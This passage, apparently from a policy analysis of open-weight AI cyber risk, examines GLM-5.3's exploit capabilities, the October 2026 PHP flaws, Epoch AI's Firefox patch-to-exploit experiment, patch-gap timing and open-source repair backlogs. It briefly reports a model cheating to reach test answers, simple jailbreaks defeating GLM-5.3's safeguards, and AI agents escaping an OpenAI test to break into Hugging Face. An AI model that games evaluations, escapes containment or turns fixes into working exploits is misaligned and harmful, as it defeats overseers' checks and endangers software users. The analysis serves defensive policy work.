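The totals don't show how many different flaws each model could exploit. A model could score 50 by exploiting five flaws on all ten attempts or 25 flaws on two of ten attempts each. An attacker who can retry would much prefer the model that can exploit 25. Retries also make a 12% success rate less reassuring. If every flaw gave the model a 12% chance per attempt, ten attempts at one flaw would succeed at least once about 72% of the time.

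Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to make a free rival look dangerous, while Z.ai has one to make the model look powerful. Because the same result suits both companies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The tests by the government and by Irregular, an AI security firm, are better evidence.

*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though it still trailed the leading models. Counting a single success is generous, because an attacker on a live network may set off an alarm at the first failure. In separate tests, the model broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers, according to *Open-weight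 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This doesn't invalidate the three completed attacks, but testers need to check how a model earned a high score, since finding a published answer takes no hacking skill.

Based on these results, GLM-5.3 was clearly the strongest open model for cyberattacks up to that point, and probably close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. This roughly fits the 6-to-7-month lag that Barry measured. GLM-5.3 was still behind the best closed models of autumn 2026.

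### Who already had something as good

In the evidence step of Kapoor and colleagues' method, analysts assess what an open release adds beyond older tools and closed models. What GLM-5.3 adds depends on whether the task is finding flaws or exploiting them.

People had plenty of other ways to find flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the bugs Mythos was finding without using such models. Fuzzers were free, and people could also use a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which researchers later used to find critical flaws in widely used software. Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about monitoring apply here too. Their 2024 verdict of low marginal risk for discovery therefore holds up better than one might expect, even against a model far stronger than any they had seen.

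Neither fuzzers nor Metasploit can build a new exploit, and Kimi K3, an earlier open model, had taken none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to the last stage. Closed models were therefore the only serious substitute, and access to them was uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploitation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In June, Axios reported that OpenAI had made one of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and that it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A registered bank could therefore use a model at least as good as GLM-5.3, while a criminal had to pose as a legitimate customer, steal access or get past the safeguards of a general-purpose model.

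Safeguards seem to make a real difference, at least against unsophisticated attempts to bypass them. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that the model can also benefit defenders.

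The following table is a rough estimate of what the release added to exploit building for different groups.

| Group | Best substitute before GLM-5.3 | What the release probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations registered for restricted closed models | Those models | Privacy and independence from the provider |
| Small security teams and volunteer maintainers | General closed models, which may refuse to build exploits | A model that can test whether a flaw is dangerous |
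| State agencies and skilled criminals | Their own experts, and closed models where they could get access | Speed and privacy, and fewer lost accounts |
| Less skilled criminals | Metasploit, rented ransomware and weaker open models | Exploits that nobody had packaged for them, if they could run and direct the model |

In theory, less skilled criminals gain the most, but they would find the model hard to run. Z.ai also published a variant, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 160 GB, more than ten times as much as the small model behind PromptLock. These criminals could rent a server or pay a company that hosts the model, but they would give up some of the privacy that made an open model attractive.

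A criminal also needs more than a new exploit. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which includes brokers, payment systems and markets for attack tools. Saxe expects the larger change to come from private AI agents that help with many tasks, letting one person manage a team of them through an intrusion. If Saxe is right, a benchmark of exploits misses much of the risk, and Irregular's multi-stage scenarios come closer to measuring it.

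The capability that an open release adds for exploit building is therefore no longer "low". GLM-5.3 gave a scarce capability to people whom closed-model providers were trying to exclude. This conclusion is about capability and would hold even if nobody had yet used the model to hurt anyone.

### Black October

In October 2026 researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws in widely used software, and commentators began to call the month "Black October". Lambert names flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and in GitLab, a service where programmers store and build code. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) also applies the label to a wave of reported cyber incidents. Disclosures and incidents are different, however. A defender may have found a disclosed flaw first and have a fix ready, so a record month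 for disclosures could be good news.

The PHP case was both good and bad news. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take control of the computer behind a website. The PHP Foundation announced that a release on 21 October would fix two critical vulnerabilities, both rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The people preparing the fix had agreed to keep the details secret until then, but the details got out more than six hours early.

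Many site owners took precautions. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and other sites, including the bookmarking service Pinboard, went offline. The Internet Archive was attacked soon after the announcement and went down for a while. Governments issued warnings, according to International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* (2026). The outages it describes were temporary, and some were precautions by the owners rather than damage by an attacker.

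### Which models, and whose

Researchers are known to have used a closed model to find the PHP flaws. Mowshowitz reports that several groups identified them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Dan Lorenc, whose team helped test the fixes, heard one Friday that something was coming in PHP, but no details. That night the team found the same flaw with its own harness, an unnamed "frontier model" and the prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Knowing there was something to find must have helped, but the search still took little expertise.

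It is less clear how the attackers learned of the flaw. Amazon saw attacks on it as early as 17 October, four days before the planned disclosure. The attackers might have found it with an AI model, open or closed, or heard about it from someone in the growing circle of people preparing the fix. They might also have known about it since 2024, without any help from AI. The flaw was 14 years old, and somebody had already found it that year, when it did not seem significant.

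GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks when the attacks began. That is no reason to think that GLM-5.3 had anything to do with them. Better closed models were available over the same period, and one of those had found the flaw. If anything, the PHP case supports the view that closed models were already a good substitute for discovery. (This assumes that the researchers used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that ordinary customers could also use. If they had special access, it supports that view much less.)

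It is more worrying that the old flaw has become important. Mowshowitz says that many more bugs are significant now. This is probably because models have become better at turning them into attacks. Software projects have long lists of minor bugs that nobody fixed because exploiting them looked too hard. A model that builds exploits could make some of those bugs dangerous without finding any new ones. The 2024 assessment, which looked at the discovery of flaws, could not have detected that marginal risk.

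The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October is even weaker evidence about open models. Lambert mentions it but cautions that the industry has a very long history of hacks. The FBI blamed North Korea. After investigating, Binance described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of its own AI tools.

There are few documented cases of attackers using open models to find flaws. LameHug used an open model to write routine commands, not to look for vulnerabilities. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described researchers' fears about GLM-5.2 but also reported that the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were mostly poor. According to Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

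The record of legitimate use is better. It includes Z.ai's 2,436 flaws and an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on Firefox. During the PHP emergency, the Internet Archive used Claude to repair its older versions of PHP and "local models" to run simulated attacks on its own systems. The local models were presumably open-weight, since the Archive could run them itself. They may have been more practical for this work because a closed model might have refused, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

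This imbalance doesn't prove that defenders use open models more than attackers do, since attackers rarely report their successes.

### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Lambert went further, concluding from the lack of attacks that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In the post of 6 October, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had "by all measures" crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview look so dangerous, and that little seemed to have changed in the month since its release. According to Lambert, the leading critics of open models had made a falsifiable prediction, that current open models would cripple cyber infrastructure and cause harm not seen before AI, and were "set up to be wrong".

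Some critics replied that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. Lambert went back to what people had said when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and found a range of predictions. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". Mowshowitz expected "chaos", with attackers getting previously unknown exploits for essentially all software. Lambert considered this last warning more reasonable than the others.

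So Lambert was right that at least one prominent person had predicted a disaster. The charge that the predictions failed is weaker, because Wiblin was talking about criminals getting Mythos Preview in April, which did not happen, and Anthropic said only "could" and gave no date. Chmura (2026) gave a warning that is easier to check in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Three weeks after the announcement, Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software to increase over the following months, raising the risk of large-scale disruption and data breaches in critical infrastructure. The PHP attacks partly fit this, but one episode doesn't establish an increase.

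GLM-5.3 is also a poor stand-in for a leak in April. By the time its weights came out, defenders had known for months that such models were coming, and those in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After a leak in April, attackers would have had the model before most of that work was done. Limited harm in September is therefore evidence mainly about releasing a model like Mythos after defenders have had a head start.

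The period was also short, with less than six weeks between the release of GLM-5.3's weights and Lambert's post. The Binance thieves spent longer than that preparing. If a gang had started using GLM-5.3 for a similar operation on the day of its release, nobody would have known by 6 October. If Saxe is right about where the harm will come from, it would show up as more ordinary break-ins, which investigators would struggle to trace to any particular model.

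As with the warnings, it is hard to say what would refute Lambert's own forecast. An "acceleration" without a "step change" could mean 10% more serious incidents or three times as many.

On 30 October, after the PHP emergency, Lambert published a partial revision that largely stood by the earlier post. In it, Lambert doubted the word "fine", stressed not being a cyber expert, and gave more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly predicted a new era of instability. Lambert still distinguished technology companies having to work extra hard from public infrastructure going down, and so far only the first had happened. Lambert saw reports of strained emergency response teams as "the system working". Lambert also holds that open models provide some balance between attack and defence, and the Internet Archive's use of local models is a small example.

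Others were more worried about how close October had come to serious harm. Brewster Kahle of the Internet Archive said that without the work people did that night, there could have been "no lights, no traffic signals". Mowshowitz thought it was lucky that the early attacks had not spread much further. Neither can show what would have happened otherwise, but both have a point that much depended on the maintainers hearing of the flaw in time to prepare a fix.

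That is probably the best argument against Lambert's claim about April. Lambert may well be right that the world would have coped, since most attacks need much more than an exploit and the internet has survived serious flaws before. But Lorenc's team found the PHP flaw in one night with a one-line prompt. If anyone could have downloaded a model that could do this in April, the first person to find the flaw might not have reported it to the PHP maintainers.

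## The Firefox experiment and the speed of patching

The PHP maintainers tried to keep their fix secret until they could ship it. Mozilla puts security fixes into the Firefox browser's public source code before the next version ships, and describes them as ordinary improvements so that they don't stand out. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could spot those fixes and attack Firefox before users received them.

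### Six releases and six working attacks

Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day it came out. They asked for a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it and send the file to the attacker. On a real victim's computer, such a file could contain passwords or login cookies. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours to find an exploit, and the fastest attempt took 12. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

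According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the experiment, the model was told at the start to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and got no further help. It had to work out which changes concerned security. GPT-4 had an easier task in 2024, when Fang and colleagues gave it a description of each flaw.

Preparing the experiment cost far more than $1,000. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, or at least $16,700 per version, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. Ament and colleagues designed the set-up to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker wouldn't have Epoch AI's researchers to get it working. The $1,000 is therefore better read as the cost of one more attack for someone who already has a working set-up.

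The six successes are also less independent than they look. On the most recent versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw, which KIberblick reports it found by itself in every attempt. A single repair by Mozilla might therefore have stopped several of the attacks. The need for this flaw also means that the experiment tested discovery as well as the use of public fixes.

Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, but it is unclear whether such attacks would still work against Firefox 159.

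Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The fairer comparison for that sum is the $100,000 or more that Epoch AI spent on all its Firefox work, not the $1,000 for Firefox. The failure does show that the $1,000 figure does not apply to browsers in general. Ament and colleagues do not treat it as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

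### A race between reading a fix and installing it

The experiment tests an assumption in the 2024 assessments that got little attention at the time. Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, but that advantage depends on users installing each fix before an attacker can turn it into an exploit.

Suppose Mozilla publishes a fix on day 0, an attacker has a working attack on day 2, and the fix reaches users on day 14. The attacker then has 12 days to use it. If the fix reaches users on day 1 instead, the attack works only against people who put off updating. The time left to the attacker is the patch gap minus the time it takes to build the attack, or zero if building it takes longer than the gap.

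| Patch gap | Time left if the attack takes 2 days | Time left if the attack takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 days | 13.5 days |
| 7 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 1 day | None | 12 hours |

Cutting the gap from 14 days to 7 more than halves the exposure from a single fix, but it helps less when fixes appear all the time. If one usable fix became public every day, an attacker who needed two days to exploit each one would have about 12 to choose from with a two-week gap and about 5 with a one-week gap. Since one is enough, users would be exposed continuously unless the gap fell below two days.

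Epoch AI's results look a lot like this. The six releases came out over 40 days, about one a week, and the model built an attack on each in under two days. A user who installed every update on the day it appeared would still have been vulnerable, because the fix was in Mozilla's public code before it was in any stable release.

Finding more flaws makes the problem worse for a while. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that since February, Mozilla has used Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models to look for flaws and has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla also halved its release cycle. If fixes now wait half as long to ship, about 3.5 times as many are public but unshipped at any given moment (7 × ½).

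Firefox 159 alone contained 167 security patches, according to *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Such counts have risen partly because Mozilla changed how it reports flaws. It now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw its own staff find, where it used to group them, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026).

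Each fix also permanently removes a flaw from every browser that installs it. This benefit may well outweigh the temporary danger, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. But Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some of the flaws that stronger models found first. When defenders get the best closed model, attackers with a weaker open model therefore get hints from the resulting fixes, a side effect that neither 2024 assessment covered.

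### How fast attackers and organisations move

Attackers have started to do this outside the laboratory. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a tool it had found on an attacker's exposed server. The tool watched popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, wrote an exploit for the flaw and launched it, all without human involvement (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*).

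An earlier campaign did measurable harm. On 31 August a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws in a print-management server, four days after the flaws became public. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, reports that the agents started with an empty workspace and made their first break-in less than four hours later. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

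KIberblick mentions an even faster reaction from August, when within ten minutes someone scanned a public security fix by a maintainer of the programming language OCaml. But scanning is only a first step. People reported these individual cases because they were fast, so they show what attackers can do, not the average speed across all flaws.

Mozilla can also release fixes quickly. When competitors demonstrated two attacks on Firefox at a hacking contest in 2025, it released fixes 11 hours after the second, beating its earlier record of 21 hours, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025). A one-day gap is therefore realistic for a single urgent flaw, but much harder to achieve for 167 fixes at once.

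Many organisations take far longer to install a fix than Mozilla takes to ship one. Guo and colleagues give an average of 471 days for hospital systems. If a software maker ships a fix in 14 days and a hospital takes another 471 to install it, the whole process takes 485 days. Cutting the maker's time to one day would shorten that by less than 3%.

Such a hospital was already exposed for more than a year when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit, so cutting that to two days adds little to its exposure. The greater risk is probably that, with exploits easier to write, attackers will find it worthwhile to target old flaws the hospital still has not patched.

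### What the open release adds

Skilled people have attacked software through the patch gap for decades, but few attackers had the expertise and speed the work demanded. Anthropic describes the historical bottleneck as a shortage of people who can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. At the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed for a human expert, $1,000 buys 20 hours, and probably very few people could build one of these attacks in that time at that rate.

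Closed models could do some of this work before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for 8 of them without human help. GLM-5.3's six successes out of six don't show that it is the better model, because Anthropic counted individual patches, while Epoch AI counted releases and let the model choose among all the public fixes. The goals also differed, since Mythos Preview had to run its own code in the browser and GLM-5.3 had to steal a file.

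Mythos Preview was also unavailable to most people. Anthropic found that its public models could build exploits from patches too, though fewer. It tested them with their safeguards switched off, whereas an attacker would have to get past those safeguards first. The best test of the marginal risk would be to give an ordinary closed model, with its safeguards on, the same six Firefox releases and the same $1,000.

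It is less obvious how much publishing the weights contributed to Epoch AI's result. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through online providers and paid by the request, much as they would have for a closed model. They described the task as a security exercise, and none of the providers, including Z.ai, blocked them. If Z.ai had kept the weights private and sold the same access with the same weak controls, Epoch AI could have run the same experiment.

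The open weights matter once someone tries to stop the misuse. If Z.ai introduced strict monitoring, customers who use its model for attacks could run the same model through another provider or on a rented server.

The print-server campaign is the strongest evidence so far that attackers benefit from open weights in practice. Ezra and Zhang write that the agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, not one from a leading US laboratory. One person did what would previously have taken a team, using a model that no provider could reliably withdraw. The campaign began five weeks before Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed since the release of GLM-5.3, though it may have used a different model. It doesn't prove that the attack required open weights, because a skilled gang could perhaps have written the same exploits within four days, and a closed model might have served as well if its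 provider hadn't noticed.

The open release therefore probably helps someone with some technical skill, a few thousand dollars and no access to a restricted closed model a good deal. Its effect on complete beginners is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much of Epoch AI's preparation they could manage or copy from someone else.

### Faster releases and their limits

The most direct remedy is to ship fixes sooner. Firefox and Chrome both moved to weekly updates in 2026, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, because their attacks took less than two days. Mozilla's engineers say a browser needs several days of testing before a release. Without those tests, a faulty fix could break the browser for many of its 200 million users.

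Daily releases would be even harder for a volunteer project. Somebody, often working in their spare time, has to review and test each fix and deal with the complaints when it breaks something.

Letting AI write the fixes would help less than one might hope. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two closed models to repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions, and few of the patches fully worked. Many patches blocked only some of the routes to a flaw, or passed the tests without removing the cause. A partial fix is especially bad in the patch gap, because it shows attackers where to look and leaves the flaw exploitable.

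### Hiding and staggering fixes

Maintainers can also try to limit the information available to attackers. Mozilla withholds the details of a fixed flaw until most users have updated. It has also gone back to keeping certain tests secret until the fix ships, since a test for whether an old flaw has returned can reveal how the flaw works. GLM-5.3 still recognized security fixes described as ordinary improvements, so Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fixes themselves private until they are ready to ship.

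This is a sacrifice for an open-source project, because outside contributors cannot review or test code they cannot see, and a small group has to do work that a larger community used to share. Other projects that reuse the code may also get the fix later, unless the maintainers tell them about it in advance, and each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely.

Secrecy may not last long anyway. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Lorenc's team did much the same with PHP. Keeping the source code private doesn't prevent this either, because a model can compare the compiled programs from before and after a patch. Mythos Preview built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. It is unclear whether open models can do this yet, but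 Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow.

Mozilla also plans to stagger its fixes. As with Chrome, an attacker generally needs one flaw to take over the page-displaying process and another to escape the sandbox. If fixes for both kinds of flaw are public but unshipped for the same three days each week, an attacker has hints about both during those days. Publishing the two kinds of fix at different times, so that these periods never overlap, would give the attacker hints about only one kind at a time, and the attacker would have to find the other flaw without help.

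GLM-5.3 found the other flaw without help on the most recent versions, so staggering alone would not have stopped those attacks. Staggering should work better as Mozilla's own searches remove the flaws that such a model can find. But one fix may have to wait for another, which leaves the unfixed flaw open to anyone who already knows about it. Mozilla says it doesn't want to slow down repairs, and it had not set a date for the change by the end of October.

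### Automatic updates

Automatic updates shorten the other part of the delay, between the release of a fix and its installation. In October 2026 Mozilla learned that attackers could use stolen keys to impersonate websites, and it blocked the affected certificates for all Firefox users with standard settings in under three hours. Nobody had to install an update or restart the browser. This case was unusually easy because Mozilla only had to change a list that Firefox already checks, while most flaws require new code.

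Automatic updates can also fail everywhere at once. A hospital has good reasons to test an update before installing it on the computers that run its scanners, even though every day of testing gives attackers more time. Automatic updates also make the software vendor's update system a more attractive target, because an attacker who takes it over can send malicious code to every user.

Many open-source maintainers cannot update their users' software themselves. Like the makers of phone chips, the maintainer of a small library has to wait for other companies to ship the fix in their products. KIberblick reports that the researchers worry most about routers and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. The maintainer may finish a fix within a day, but a router's owner may still wait months for it, and during that time anyone with GLM-5.3 can study the public code.

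## Whether defenders have adopted the tools

Mozilla has paid security staff, a quick way to reach 200 million users, and access to the best models from two AI companies. Most defenders have nothing comparable. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders in general would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them. By mid-2026 about 200 organisations had a better tool than almost any attacker. But in open-source software that tool found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them, and there is very little evidence about how other defenders were doing.

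### Access through Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that build or run important software. Nearly all the founding members that Anthropic (2026) named were large American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, though the non-profit Linux Foundation was also one. About 50 partners had access to the model in the first weeks.

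By 22 May those partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. It argued that publishing details before users install the fixes would help attackers. That is reasonable, but it means nobody outside can check the best-known figure about Glasswing, which is the company's own.

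Anthropic has published much more about a separate search, in which it ran Mythos Preview on over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62%) were high or critical.

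### Who had to wait

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them.

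JPMorganChase was the only bank in the first group, according to S&P Global. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access in the June expansion. CPO Magazine reports that this followed weeks of concern that Europe was being left behind.

Axios reported in April that CISA, the US agency that helps protect power plants and banks, did not have Mythos Preview, even though some other government agencies were using it. CISA got access in June, but about a week later an official told Defense One (2026) that the White House had not yet set clear parameters for using the model.

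The programme's reach was wider than the one-in-a-thousand figure suggests, because a partner's fix protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small clinic benefits if the maker of its patient-record system is a partner, but it gets no help with its own mistakes, such as letting anyone on the internet reach its login page.

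Partners that joined in the June expansion also had only about three months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. To get the kind of head start that counts in Commey's formula, a water company that joined then had to find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the fixes in that time.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of a defender relying on an open model is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had detected the break-in. According to Aspen Digital, the intruders were AI agents that had escaped from a test OpenAI was running on its own models.

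The responders had a log of more than 17,000 events. They needed to know what the intruder had done and in what order, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which actions were decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the responders first sent the log to closed models through the providers' commercial services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

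The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline. They finished in hours and say the job usually takes days. Neither the attacker's data nor the passwords in the records left the company.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues doubted that a provider could tell a defender's request from an attacker's. They were thinking of attackers getting through, but at Hugging Face the same difficulty led a provider to turn a defender away. Letting attackers through lowers the marginal risk of an open release, and turning defenders away raises its marginal benefit.

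This case shows that an open model can be good enough for a demanding piece of defensive work, and that a closed model's safeguards can fail a defender in the middle of an emergency. One case can't show how often either happens. Nobody gave the same log to a closed model with its safeguards off, or published a comparison of GLM-5.2's timeline with a human investigator's. "Hours instead of days" is the team's own estimate, and the company has some interest in open models looking useful because its business is sharing models.

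It also has AI engineers and powerful computers. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether an organisation without an expensive server could manage with a much smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop machines. Neither offered a test, and a hospital's IT department would need to know before an attack whether a smaller model was good enough.

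A closed model might also have worked if Hugging Face had arranged special access in advance. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. Hugging Face recommended having a capable model tested and ready to run on one's own machines before anything goes wrong. It did not treat its experience as an argument against safeguards.

The case is weaker evidence in favor of later open releases. GLM-5.2 was already public and was sufficient for the work, so publishing GLM-5.3's weights the following month added nothing to this particular benefit. An assessment that counts only the risks a release adds beyond those of earlier open models should count its benefits the same way.

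### What a fix costs

Investigating an attack and finding flaws are both things a defender can do largely alone. Repair usually involves other people. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a bug-finding campaign into five parts:

| Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| C<sub>G</sub>, generation | Running the model to produce possible flaws |
| C<sub>V</sub>, validation | Reproducing each one and removing false alarms and duplicates |
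| C<sub>I</sub>, impact | Showing, where necessary, what an attacker could do with the flaw |
| C<sub>R</sub>, remediation package | Preparing tests, a patch and an explanation for the reviewer |
| C<sub>T</sub>, triage | Deciding what comes first, then reviewing and shipping the fix |

If a model produces N possible flaws and a share π of them are real, the cost of each accepted fix is:

(C<sub>G</sub> + C<sub>V</sub> + C<sub>R</sub> + C<sub>T</sub>) / (N × π)

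The formula leaves out C<sub>I</sub>, since a maintainer may accept a fix without proof that anyone could exploit the flaw.

Suppose a model finds 1,000 possible flaws at $10 each, and half are real. Staff who cost $100 an hour spend two hours checking each possible flaw, then four hours preparing a fix for each real one and six hours reviewing and shipping it. (These figures are invented.) The model costs $10,000 and the staff cost $700,000, so each of the 500 fixes costs $1,420. If the model were free, each fix would still cost $1,400.

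An inaccurate model can make repair more expensive. If it produced another 1,000 reports, all of them false, the staff would spend another $200,000 checking them, and the cost of each fix would rise to $1,840.

Time is often harder to find than money. In this example, a volunteer with five spare hours a week needs two weeks for each fix, so if a model finds 20 flaws in the project, fixing them all takes 40 weeks. The release lag is four to seven months, or 17 to 30 weeks. Even a volunteer who got the best closed model on its first day would therefore probably still be fixing flaws when an open model of similar ability came out.

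### How many of the flaws get fixed

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source projects gives the best public figures on repair. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May. The November totals come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) has kept updating, and include flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

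| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled in a little over five months, but the number of reports still waiting tripled. Over this period, maintainers patched about three flaws a day, while Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day.

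These figures probably make repair look somewhat worse than it was. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Anthropic may also miss fixes that a project ships without an announcement, and maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports. On the other hand, "patched" means only that the project has released a fix, which users may not have installed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the November total leaves out many reports that turned out to be duplicates, which maintainers still had to read.

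Outsiders have found few details in the public record. In June, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories, but its detailed list had stayed at 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks. The list has since grown considerably.

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed that 94% of the ones they reviewed were real. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. It also paces its reports to each project based on how many that project is already handling. In May, several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked the company to slow down.

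Unless reviewers check each report first, the maintainer has to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is, and the maintainer's time was already the scarcest resource. But if 94% of reports are correct and each takes two hours to check, reviewers would spend 2,000 hours on 1,000 reports to remove about 60 false alarms, or about 33 hours for each one.

Repair went much faster where a company was fixing its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning code, used a weaker, publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than 20 times the 97 open-source patches known by 22 May. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the fixing, since an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a private disclosure process. Mosk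 found that attackers exploited a smaller share of disclosed flaws within a month for the large firms in Glasswing, which also suggests that well-staffed defenders can keep up.

AI can take over part of the repair work. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that in the final the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them (80%). They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 (61%).

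These rates are far above the 12% in Anthropic's figures, but they measure something else. The contest counted a patch if it stopped the attack and the program still passed its tests. A maintainer also has to understand the change and maintain it for years. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found that patches can pass their tests without removing the cause of the flaw. In the terms Pesoli and colleagues use, the contest systems greatly reduced C<sub>R</sub> but left much of C<sub>T</sub>.

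Even after a fix ships, it has to reach users. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on CISA's list of those under active attack has risen from 32 days to 43. Over the same period, models got much better at finding and fixing flaws.

### Gold Eagle

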